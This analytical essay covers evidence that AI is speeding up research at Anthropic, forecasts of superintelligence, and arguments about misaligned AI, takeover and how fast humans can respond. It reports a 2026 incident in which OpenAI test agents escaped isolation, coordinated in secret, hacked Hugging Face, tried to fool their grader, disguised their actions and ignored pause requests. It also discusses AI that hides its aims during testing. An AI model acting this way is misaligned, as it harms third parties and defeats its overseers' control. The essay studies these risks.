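*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what such secrecy can leave out. Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in a confidential version was just below two. Anthropic suspected that this was too high, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could easily have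 imagined a much smaller number.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

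None of this is full recursive self-improvement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and a December disclosure supports this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that better algorithms have been the main source of capability growth in recent years (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

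Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a form of perplexity, after OpenAI had published its own. The loss has fallen over time at both companies. It is measured before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can't be the only source of progress. The falling loss does not show that progress sped up or that AI was responsible for it.

A software-only feedback loop would have to produce better algorithms, since these can run on existing chips. But people were finding better algorithms long before AI could help, so Kaplan's account doesn't show how much of the recent progress came from AI. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that trains its final model cheaply may still have used many chips to test the ideas behind it.

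Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that those chips account for much of the speed-up. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. AI's extra labour alone would therefore have produced about 46 percentage points of the 100 percent increase, and the rest would have depended on extra computing power. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share falls below half once growth in research computing power is included.

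Only AI's direct contribution to the increase is relevant to a software-only intelligence explosion, because such an explosion has to keep going without a matching increase in chips. AI may also have caused the rest of the past year's increase indirectly, if Anthropic would not have wanted so many extra chips without it.

New training methods could also have caused a temporary boost, as *METR Time Horizons* argued about reinforcement learning. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks AI is the main reason progress is still fast now, but the evidence for treating the two periods differently is among the material Anthropic removed. If the pace held up through 2027, after reinforcement learning had taken up a large share of computing budgets, a temporary boost would become a much less plausible explanation.

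Anthropic may also have been catching up. If it started a year ten points behind its rivals on the index and drew level while they gained ten, it would have gained 20 points, but the best models in the world would have improved no faster than usual. This could explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR suggests two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. It also allows that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

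Revenue also provides weaker independent evidence of acceleration than it first appears to. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic's rising share of the total would have raised the combined growth rate even if neither company's own growth rate had increased.

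These explanations can all be partly true, and none rules out a substantial contribution from AI. Anthropic's experiments show that Claude can do a good deal of real research work, which very likely helps the company move faster. There is strong evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but only weak evidence that AI alone has doubled the pace.

### From faster research to an intelligence explosion

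Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis of the feedback loop, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's report changed his mind a lot about when AI will fully automate AI research. He now expects this sooner, because AI is already much better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He became only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after automation until there is superintelligence.

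An explosion in AI progress depends on a loop, which Davidson breaks into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop can be strong at one stage and weak at another, so a large gain in labour does not guarantee an explosion.

The new evidence is strongest on the step from capability to labour. A moderate rise in AI capability seems to have produced a large increase in useful research labour. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that each point on Epoch's index added about 9 percent to research productivity, while self-sustaining acceleration needed about 15 percent per point. If staff are right, their gain has since tripled, from fourfold to twelvefold. That would exceed 15 percent per point if the tripling took fewer than about eight points on the index. The comparison is rough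 because it compares a poll with informal reports, but it shows how quickly a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself in spring could have become strong enough by autumn.

Davidson is more cautious about whether extra labour increases research effort proportionately. Some economists expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. Davidson thinks METR's report rules out the strong form of this view, since progress roughly doubled while only labour was growing faster than before. He had always thought it more plausible that computing power would become a bottleneck later, and that could still happen.

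This argument fails if Tadepalli is right. If labour and experiments are such poor substitutes that progress depends entirely on whichever is scarcer, doubling both would still double progress, so the past year would look the same as it would without a bottleneck. Outsiders could tell the difference only if they knew how much computing power Anthropic's researchers used for experiments. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasises that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for Davidson's side, but Anthropic removed the details.

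Another worry is that many new algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a feedback loop without more chips would miss those gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers this a real but probably small problem. In his invented example, a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If a company compared its current algorithms with those of several years ago at today's scale, it would credit the algorithms with gains that also required years of growth in computing power. Davidson guesses that companies instead compare algorithms every few months, and training runs grow much less in that time. He wants companies to publish the data needed to settle the question.

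Davidson updates only slightly on the last stage, from research effort to capability. Some recent progress came from discoveries, such as how to use reinforcement learning, that gave unusually large gains for the effort. He argues that anyone who doubts AI's role in the acceleration should update more on this stage, because something must have sped up progress. But a discovery that companies can make only once does not make later discoveries easier, so a temporary boost from reinforcement learning would be only weak evidence about the long run.

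Davidson concludes that the loop "still could go either way". He adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the acceleration then stopped, and he doubts society could cope with that.

### Forecasts of automation and superintelligence

The AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts more than Davidson has. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the team's forecasts had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, then gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company would rather rely on such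 an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

METR's report came out less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now consider it likely that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The team members also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to superintelligence as defined here, except that the AI would not have to be better by a wide margin.

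They reached these forecasts by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives the summer or early autumn of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028. The team's full model gives a median of February 2027 if AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is how the team reads METR's report. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate and Anthropic's internal data, and an error in either would affect several of them at once.

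In even the team's most aggressive model, there was less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. The team responded to METR's result mainly by looking for mistakes in its model, but such an unlikely result may also mean that the measurement is wrong. METR's own range includes much smaller accelerations.

Extrapolations from Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads are just as sensitive to the method. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from these figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Claude's share rose from about 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. If it gains the same number of percentage points every six months, it will reach 51 percent in February 2027. If the odds grow by the same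 factor every six months, it will reach 92 percent. Two data points are too few to show which is right, and neither calculation accounts for the possibility that the remaining work may be harder to automate.

Others who have followed the evidence closely differ in their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

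The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel previously thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's fast progress in mathematics. However, mathematics is unusually easy to check, and Anthropic's next-step test suggests that AI was still well behind good researchers in at least some decisions that are harder to check.

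Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. But Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, little more than two years after the debate. The AI Futures Project gives roughly two to three times that probability to a similar level of AI arriving by a deadline one year earlier.

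*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected from a panel in April and May 2026. The panel estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) in 2047. This milestone is demanding because a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. The panel also answered before Anthropic's autumn disclosures and METR's report. But Kokotajlo already expected in April that AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by mid-2028, so much of the disagreement predates that evidence.

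## What must be added to get from superintelligence to catastrophe

Even if the shorter forecasts are right and somebody builds a superintelligence by 2028, it doesn't follow that anyone is in danger, because a catastrophe depends on what the system does and not just on what it can do. Short versions of the argument tend to leave out this step. *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on a paper by Cappelen and colleagues, restates one with only two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows only because the second premise assumes nearly everything people disagree about.

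Four more specific claims would fill the gap:

1. The system pursues goals, and keeps pursuing them when something gets in the way.
2. Those goals conflict with human survival or human control.
3. The system can defeat people who resist it.
4. Nobody corrects the system in time.

The argument needs all four claims. A superintelligence that shared people's goals would have no reason to fight them, and one with terrible goals but no means of acting on them would be harmless. MIRI defends all four. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in them, and Bales and colleagues review the philosophical debate over them.

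### Whether it would pursue goals

MIRI argues that solving long, hard problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A project that takes months will run into unforeseen obstacles, so only a system that keeps looking for ways around them will finish it. MIRI's argument doesn't require such a system to have feelings or desires. Stockfish has neither, but it keeps working toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Since companies want AI that can finish long projects, MIRI expects them to build systems that pursue goals more and more stubbornly.

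For a system like that, a person who tries to switch it off or change its goal is an obstacle. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. In an example from Bales and colleagues, an AI trying to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers.

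Some of these intermediate goals are more plausible than others. Bales and colleagues cite an argument by Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges attempts to support the idea of power-seeking AI with mathematical proofs.

Grace objects that "goal-directed" covers very different kinds of system. A utility maximiser always takes the action with the best expected outcome, so it has a reason to control anything that could affect the result. A thermostat also pushes the world towards a goal, but it does nothing to gain control of other systems. Grace thinks there is plenty of room between the two for useful AI. A system that tries to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast as a good executive does, without ever considering manipulating everybody's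 brains. Customers might even prefer such a system, just as employers often choose staff who follow rules predictably over staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

One reply is that inconsistent preferences are easy to exploit. If a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, someone can charge it a cent for each swap around the circle until its money runs out. Capable systems would therefore tend to become utility maximisers to avoid being exploited. According to Bales and colleagues, critics have found the connection between avoiding exploitation and maximising utility less straightforward. A more practical reply is that pursuing goals is so useful for complicated tasks that training may produce it even when nobody intends it. Drexler, whom they also discuss, maintains that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind.

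AI agents that finish week-long tasks already have much of the persistence that MIRI describes. But MIRI's argument also requires a system that would treat its own shutdown as an obstacle to get around, and success on long tasks is not direct evidence of that.

### Whether its goals would conflict with people's

Engineers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by programming its goals directly, and they cannot tell from the numbers what goals it has. MIRI distinguishes two resulting problems: outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence, and inner alignment, which is getting the system to actually have that goal. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem.

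Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, but people did not end up caring about that above all else. Their taste for sweet and fatty food, for instance, was once a good guide to nutrition but now leads them to junk food. Similarly, training could produce a system that pursues something that merely coincided with high scores. Bales and colleagues give a small example in which researchers trained an AI to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. When they put it in a world without monsters, it went on collecting shields.

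MIRI says that people under a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be like crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without having anything against it.

Grace replies that AI goals only have to be close enough to human values, and nobody knows how close that is. People's values differ, yet few people would consider a future shaped by someone else's values as bad as extinction. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But image models trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose, a mistake a child might make when drawing from memory.

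The comparison shows that AI can learn a complicated human pattern very accurately, but MIRI doesn't deny this. A system could give excellent answers in an ethics test without acting on them once it had other options. Grace accepts that this could happen. If training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals, its real goals could be almost anything. If training doesn't produce such a system, Grace thinks the remaining difference from human values could be very small. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely training is to produce a system that pretends.

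Grace also points out that a takeover may not be worthwhile even for an AI with a bad goal. A system that cares only about winning its current chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources for better chess. Taking over the universe would help with most human goals, including finding romance, but nobody seriously considers it because it is so difficult. A takeover would have to be vastly easier for an AI than for a human before it became the obvious thing to do.

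Another objection is that a truly intelligent system would reflect on a monstrous goal and drop it. Müller and Cannon defend a version of this objection. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history were intelligent enough to threaten large parts of humanity but never examined their goals in this way.

They take more seriously Goertzel's point that developers' intentions and training methods will limit which goals AI systems end up with. MIRI compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. This tells us little about the goals AI systems will have unless training picks them more or less at random, which it clearly doesn't. The evolution analogy is a better argument for MIRI, because natural selection wasn't random either, and humans still didn't end up with the goal of maximizing their reproduction. But evolution is a single case, and AI developers, unlike natural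 selection, can test a system and retrain it when they dislike the result.

### Whether it could defeat resistance

MIRI expects a superintelligence to win a conflict with humanity because it would invent things much faster and so have better technology, as a modern army would against one from the eleventh century. It would also hide its intentions until it was ready, and could prepare many attacks, only one of which would have to work. Some economists' reasoning suggests that it would prefer trade to war, since even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that once people had cars, they did not keep "trading" with horses for their labour, but turned many of them into glue.

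Grace doubts that intelligence alone brings this kind of power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks to knowledge and cooperation built up over many generations. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. So a system somewhat smarter than any person should not be able to out-invent a whole society. Smarter creatures also don't always control others. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. An AI might also start with no money, no legal rights and nobody's trust, and face people who have powerful AI tools of their own.

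These are good reasons to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could take over the world. They are weaker against MIRI's nation of fast-thinking scientists, because a nation can accumulate knowledge and divide up work. Grace agrees that the quantity of AI thinking matters, since AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Companies can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a trained model, so the quantity could become large quite soon. But to take over, the copies would also have to work together against people while their owners kept most of them busy with other things. MIRI's comparison with armies doesn't support this extra assumption.

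Grace then applies the same argument to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do far more than any individual, and seek power. They cause real problems, but people do not generally expect them to end the world. One could reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. Grace responds that this difference should then be stated as a premise in the argument about AI. That is fair, and the premise is easy to add, because an organisation made up of AI systems need not contain anyone who would object. The comparison does not refute the argument, but it shows that superhuman ability and imperfect goals are not enough by themselves to lead to catastrophe.

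### Where speed enters

AI developers usually find out what is wrong with a system by using it, and then fix it. MIRI thinks this will stop working with superintelligence, because the first serious failure could leave no chance to fix anything. Tests on weaker systems might not help, since a system with no chance of taking over has no reason to try. A more capable system might detect that it was being tested and behave well until its release. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness among the argument's preconditions. Discovering the problem would not be enough either, because a careless competitor could carry on even if one careful company stopped.

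Engineers learn a great deal from tests, although tests always differ from real use. A new drug can work outside the trial even though the patients are different. A difference matters only if it affects the result. If an AI is hiding its aims, the result depends heavily on whether it has a chance to take over. If it isn't hiding anything, the tests may be a fair guide. How much we can learn from the tests therefore depends on whether training would produce an AI that hides its aims.

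The speed of AI progress affects only the last of the four claims. Faster progress does not make a system misaligned, but it shortens the time people have to notice and repair one that is, and it may remove a period in which AI about as capable as human researchers could help them do it.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Let G be the time, in years at the old pace of progress, between AI that is useful for safety research and AI that could defeat humanity. Let W be the years of safety research needed to make the second kind safe, again at the old pace. If AI makes capabilities progress c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, people finish in time only if

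W / s < G / c

Suppose that G is three years and W is two. At the old pace, people finish the safety research with a year to spare. If AI compresses three years of capabilities progress into one but doesn't speed up safety research, they finish a year late. If safety research also goes three times as fast, they finish in eight months, four months early. In this example, AI has to make safety research at least twice as fast for people to finish in time.

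Whether it would is unclear. Claude agents did better than two human researchers on the safety problem that Anthropic gave them, but people had written the scoring rules, and nobody has a scoring rule for whether a superintelligence is safe. MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers. If W is 40 years and G is three, safety research would have to speed up more than 13 times as much as capabilities research. Slowing AI progress to its old pace would then make little difference, which is one reason MIRI asks for a halt. If the necessary research takes only months, people finish with time to spare in most cases. The pace of AI progress matters most if the research takes a few years.

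### Carlsmith's estimate

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assigned probabilities to the premises of an argument much like this one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that plan with a good understanding of how power works. These systems need not be superintelligent, and Carlsmith emphasises very rapid progress less than some writers do. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true, and all cover the period up to 2070.

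| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
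| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only about 15 percent of its value would double the result, with 40 percent becoming 46 and 65 percent becoming 75. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain and keeps the other probabilities the same also gets about 10 percent.

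Nate Soares of MIRI thought the original figure was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he assigned probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument, which gave an overall probability of 77 percent. He also warned of a "multi-stage fallacy", in which splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is.

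Multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises can understate the risk of catastrophe for several reasons. Many people hesitate to assign a probability close to 100 percent. If six premises each deserve 98 percent, their product is 89 percent, but someone who cautiously assigns 90 percent to each gets only 53 percent. People also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, though this should often make the next one more likely. Finally, the premises describe only one route to catastrophe. Soares expected some additional risk from cases that break one of Carlsmith's conditions, such as a dangerous system that comes into use without anyone deciding to deploy it.

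The reply is that multiplying is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier premises into account and the list covers the important routes. Leaving steps out would not make them more likely, and a single overall guess can hide a weak step. Multiplying can also raise the estimate of catastrophe. If survival depends on four things going right and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is 59 percent. A sensible check is to divide the argument differently and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to about 5 percent, so the number of steps cannot explain most of the gap between 5 and 77 percent.

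Grouping Carlsmith's six premises to roughly match Soares's three shows where the gap between their estimates comes from. Soares's probability is about 1.6 times Carlsmith's that people will build such systems, and 2.4 times Carlsmith's that making them safe will be much harder. Soares gives a 95 percent chance that the unsafe systems would then cause an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gives about 25 percent, a factor of 3.8. So they disagree most about what happens after people deploy misaligned systems, including whether anyone could still stop them. Soares would also give much better odds of avoiding catastrophe if AI with general human-level ability came after 2070.

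### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The incident that worries Amodei took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The company had tried to isolate the tests from the internet, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online, broke into parts of the company's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers considered it the first real case of AI escaping human control. OpenAI published its findings in August, and METR and another research group, Redwood Research, released an independent 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

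According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They had already found out how to get the answers by cheating, but they believed the grading program would check how they had got them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool that program. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

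This is good evidence that present systems can pursue a goal persistently and by strange routes. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. The agents kept trying riskier things instead of giving up. Grace hoped that useful AI would not look for new and unexpected ways to reach its goal, but these agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, so cooperation between copies no longer looks far-fetched. Their cooperation was far from perfect, however, as agents got in the way of one another's work and some ignored requests to pause.

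The incident also shows that an AI can recognise a rule without reliably following it. One agent reasoned that the attack was probably unauthorised and stopped, then carried on when another agent gave it permission. Others refused to take part, and one called the group's actions "clearly unethical". OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the test environment's limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had apparently rewarded some behaviour it should have discouraged.

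Commentators disagree about whether the incident resembles the old fears about superintelligence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry sees no sign that the agents cared about their own survival apart from the task, or that they resisted being shut down. Haggstrom replies in *Going rogue* that the classic thought experiment never required a new goal. In it, an AI told to make paperclips causes disaster by pursuing that goal relentlessly and competently. Haggstrom is right about the thought experiment, and the agents' persistence fits it. But MIRI's argument also needs systems that would fight attempts to correct them, and Boudry is right that the incident provides no evidence of that.

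Cotra is more alarmed. Compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident seemed to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is best understood as a judgment about how quickly things got worse, since there is no scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. Cotra expects that within about six months of the report, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained attempts to disguise what an agent was doing. Most of these attempts looked like small tests, and they targeted the grading program, but the same tricks could have misled human investigators. Cotra acknowledges that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people.

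The agents also faced weak defences, because the tests ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later found that the usual ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It was also not running its system for monitoring the models' reasoning, which it says would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that the real lesson is that self-serving hype about rogue AI pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. The missing safeguards support at least part of this view, since ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the trouble.

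Precautions that work on these agents might not work on a superintelligence, and the incident can't show whether they would. It also can't show whether more capable systems will misbehave more or less often, because that depends partly on how companies train them from now on. But people did correct these misaligned systems after the damage had begun. OpenAI stopped the tests, paused some of its training, and began teaching its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a result of misalignment.

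The correction could have come much earlier. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent leaving messages and using the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realize how much the agents were communicating. They removed the agents' means of communication without understanding what it was for, then restarted the tests. Within days, the agents had built a new way to communicate.

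## What it means for AI to outpace human response

OpenAI had more than a month between the first sign of trouble and the attack on Hugging Face, and it still responded too late.

Whether a response comes in time depends on how long it takes and on how long the danger takes to become serious. AI outpaces human response when the response takes longer. People have to notice a danger, decide what to do about it, and carry out the decision. If these steps take N, D and C months, and the danger becomes serious after T months, people are too late when

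N + D + C > T

A slow response to a slow danger can therefore succeed, while a quick response to an even quicker danger can fail.

### A response that takes 26 months

Suppose people need six months to notice that a new AI ability is dangerous, 14 months to agree on a rule, and six months to put it into force. This table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow during those 26 months, and during a response half as long.

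| Response time | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 26 months | 7.2 doublings, or about 150-fold | 3.7 doublings, or about 13-fold |
| 13 months | 3.6 doublings, or about 12-fold | 1.9 doublings, or about 3.6-fold |

At the current pace, a horizon of 40 hours would grow to about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work, during the 26-month response, and to about 12 weeks of work during the 13-month response. The horizon would grow about as much in 26 months at the pre-2024 pace as in 13 months at the current pace, so institutions would have to work about twice as fast as they did before 2024 to face the same amount of change during each response.

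Speeding up only one step has a limited effect. If legislators decided ten times as fast, the whole response would still take more than 13 months, and even if they decided instantly, it would take 12. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude began writing so much of the company's code that human review became the slow step.

Danger is more likely to rise in steps, when a model becomes able to finish something harmful that earlier models could only start, so a horizon 150 times as long does not make AI 150 times as dangerous. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude 3 Opus in 2024, the horizon grew about 120-fold, from two seconds to four minutes, but neither model could do much damage. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.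 A model that gets stuck on the last step of an attack is of little use to an unskilled attacker, but a slightly better one could be very useful. The danger also depends on who has the model and how good the defences are.

The number of doublings during a response still matters, because more dangerous abilities could appear before the response is complete. Suppose that serious harm becomes possible four doublings after the first clear warning. At seven months per doubling, people have 28 months, so a 26-month response finishes two months early. At 3.6 months per doubling, they have a little over 14 months, and the same response is almost a year late. A 13-month response would still finish about six weeks early.

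People can also start preparing before the warning. If a suitable rule is already in force when the danger appears, most of the 26 months have already passed. But people then have to guess what kind of danger to prepare for.

### The argument from speed

Some people think speed alone could cost humanity its control over the future. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, sets out the reasoning in four premises ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

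1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people with less control over what happens, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by human standards.

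Grace and colleagues compare the problem to stopping a car. A driver travelling at 110 kilometres an hour who takes a second to react covers about 30 metres before touching the brakes, and better brakes would not shorten that distance.

The premise about rapid change covers several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, and new systems may arrive faster than earlier technologies of similar importance did. AI may also invent other things, such as weapons, unusually quickly, and society may change faster as a result. There is strong evidence that new AI systems are arriving quickly, but much less that AI will speed up everything else. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that AI may not speed up progress in general much more than other classes of technology do. Even if AI produces mathematical proofs faster, for example, it may not produce weapons faster.

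These kinds of speed also call for different responses. A legislature might keep up with a new model every few months, but not with a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Only an automatic safeguard, such as the monitoring system that OpenAI was not running during that attack, could stop those agents as they act.

The best objection to the premise that faster change reduces control is that AI can speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, as well as the dangers themselves. For example, Anthropic found that if Claude had reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users. That is a real but partial gain in detection, and it doesn't speed up decisions about how to respond, which are hard to hand over to AI when the question is whether to trust AI. Control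 therefore need not fall in proportion to the speed of change, but it falls if detection gets much faster and decisions do not.

Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, argues that if much more capable AI arrives soon after the first alarming incidents, researchers and governments will have little time to act on what they learned from those incidents. This worry is easier to support than the premise that people will have almost no part in events. A government that always responds a year late has lost a good deal of control, but it still has some influence. Human influence would become negligible only if AI made most important decisions without waiting for anyone's approval, and speed alone doesn't force people to allow that.

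The last premise assumes that human choices keep the future from going badly. AI Impacts doubts that deliberate steering has mattered much to the survival of civilisation. People survived plagues and wars for most of history without anyone steering, but for most of that time nobody had the means to destroy civilisation. Since the invention of nuclear weapons, its survival has sometimes depended on a few people having time to think. The premise also assumes that whatever replaces human choice would choose badly, which returns to the dispute over whether AI systems' goals would conflict with people's.

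Two more of the listed objections limit what the argument can establish. The destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so expecting it takes much stronger evidence than expecting a smaller disaster. The argument would also have supported worrying about many earlier technologies, so it is a poor guide to which ones to worry about. Both objections seem right. By itself, the argument gives a good reason to expect more mistakes and more serious ones, but it supports expecting extinction only when combined with the argument about misaligned superintelligence.

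### A century of change in ten years

To show what a large acceleration would be like, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines everything that people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. People first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months.

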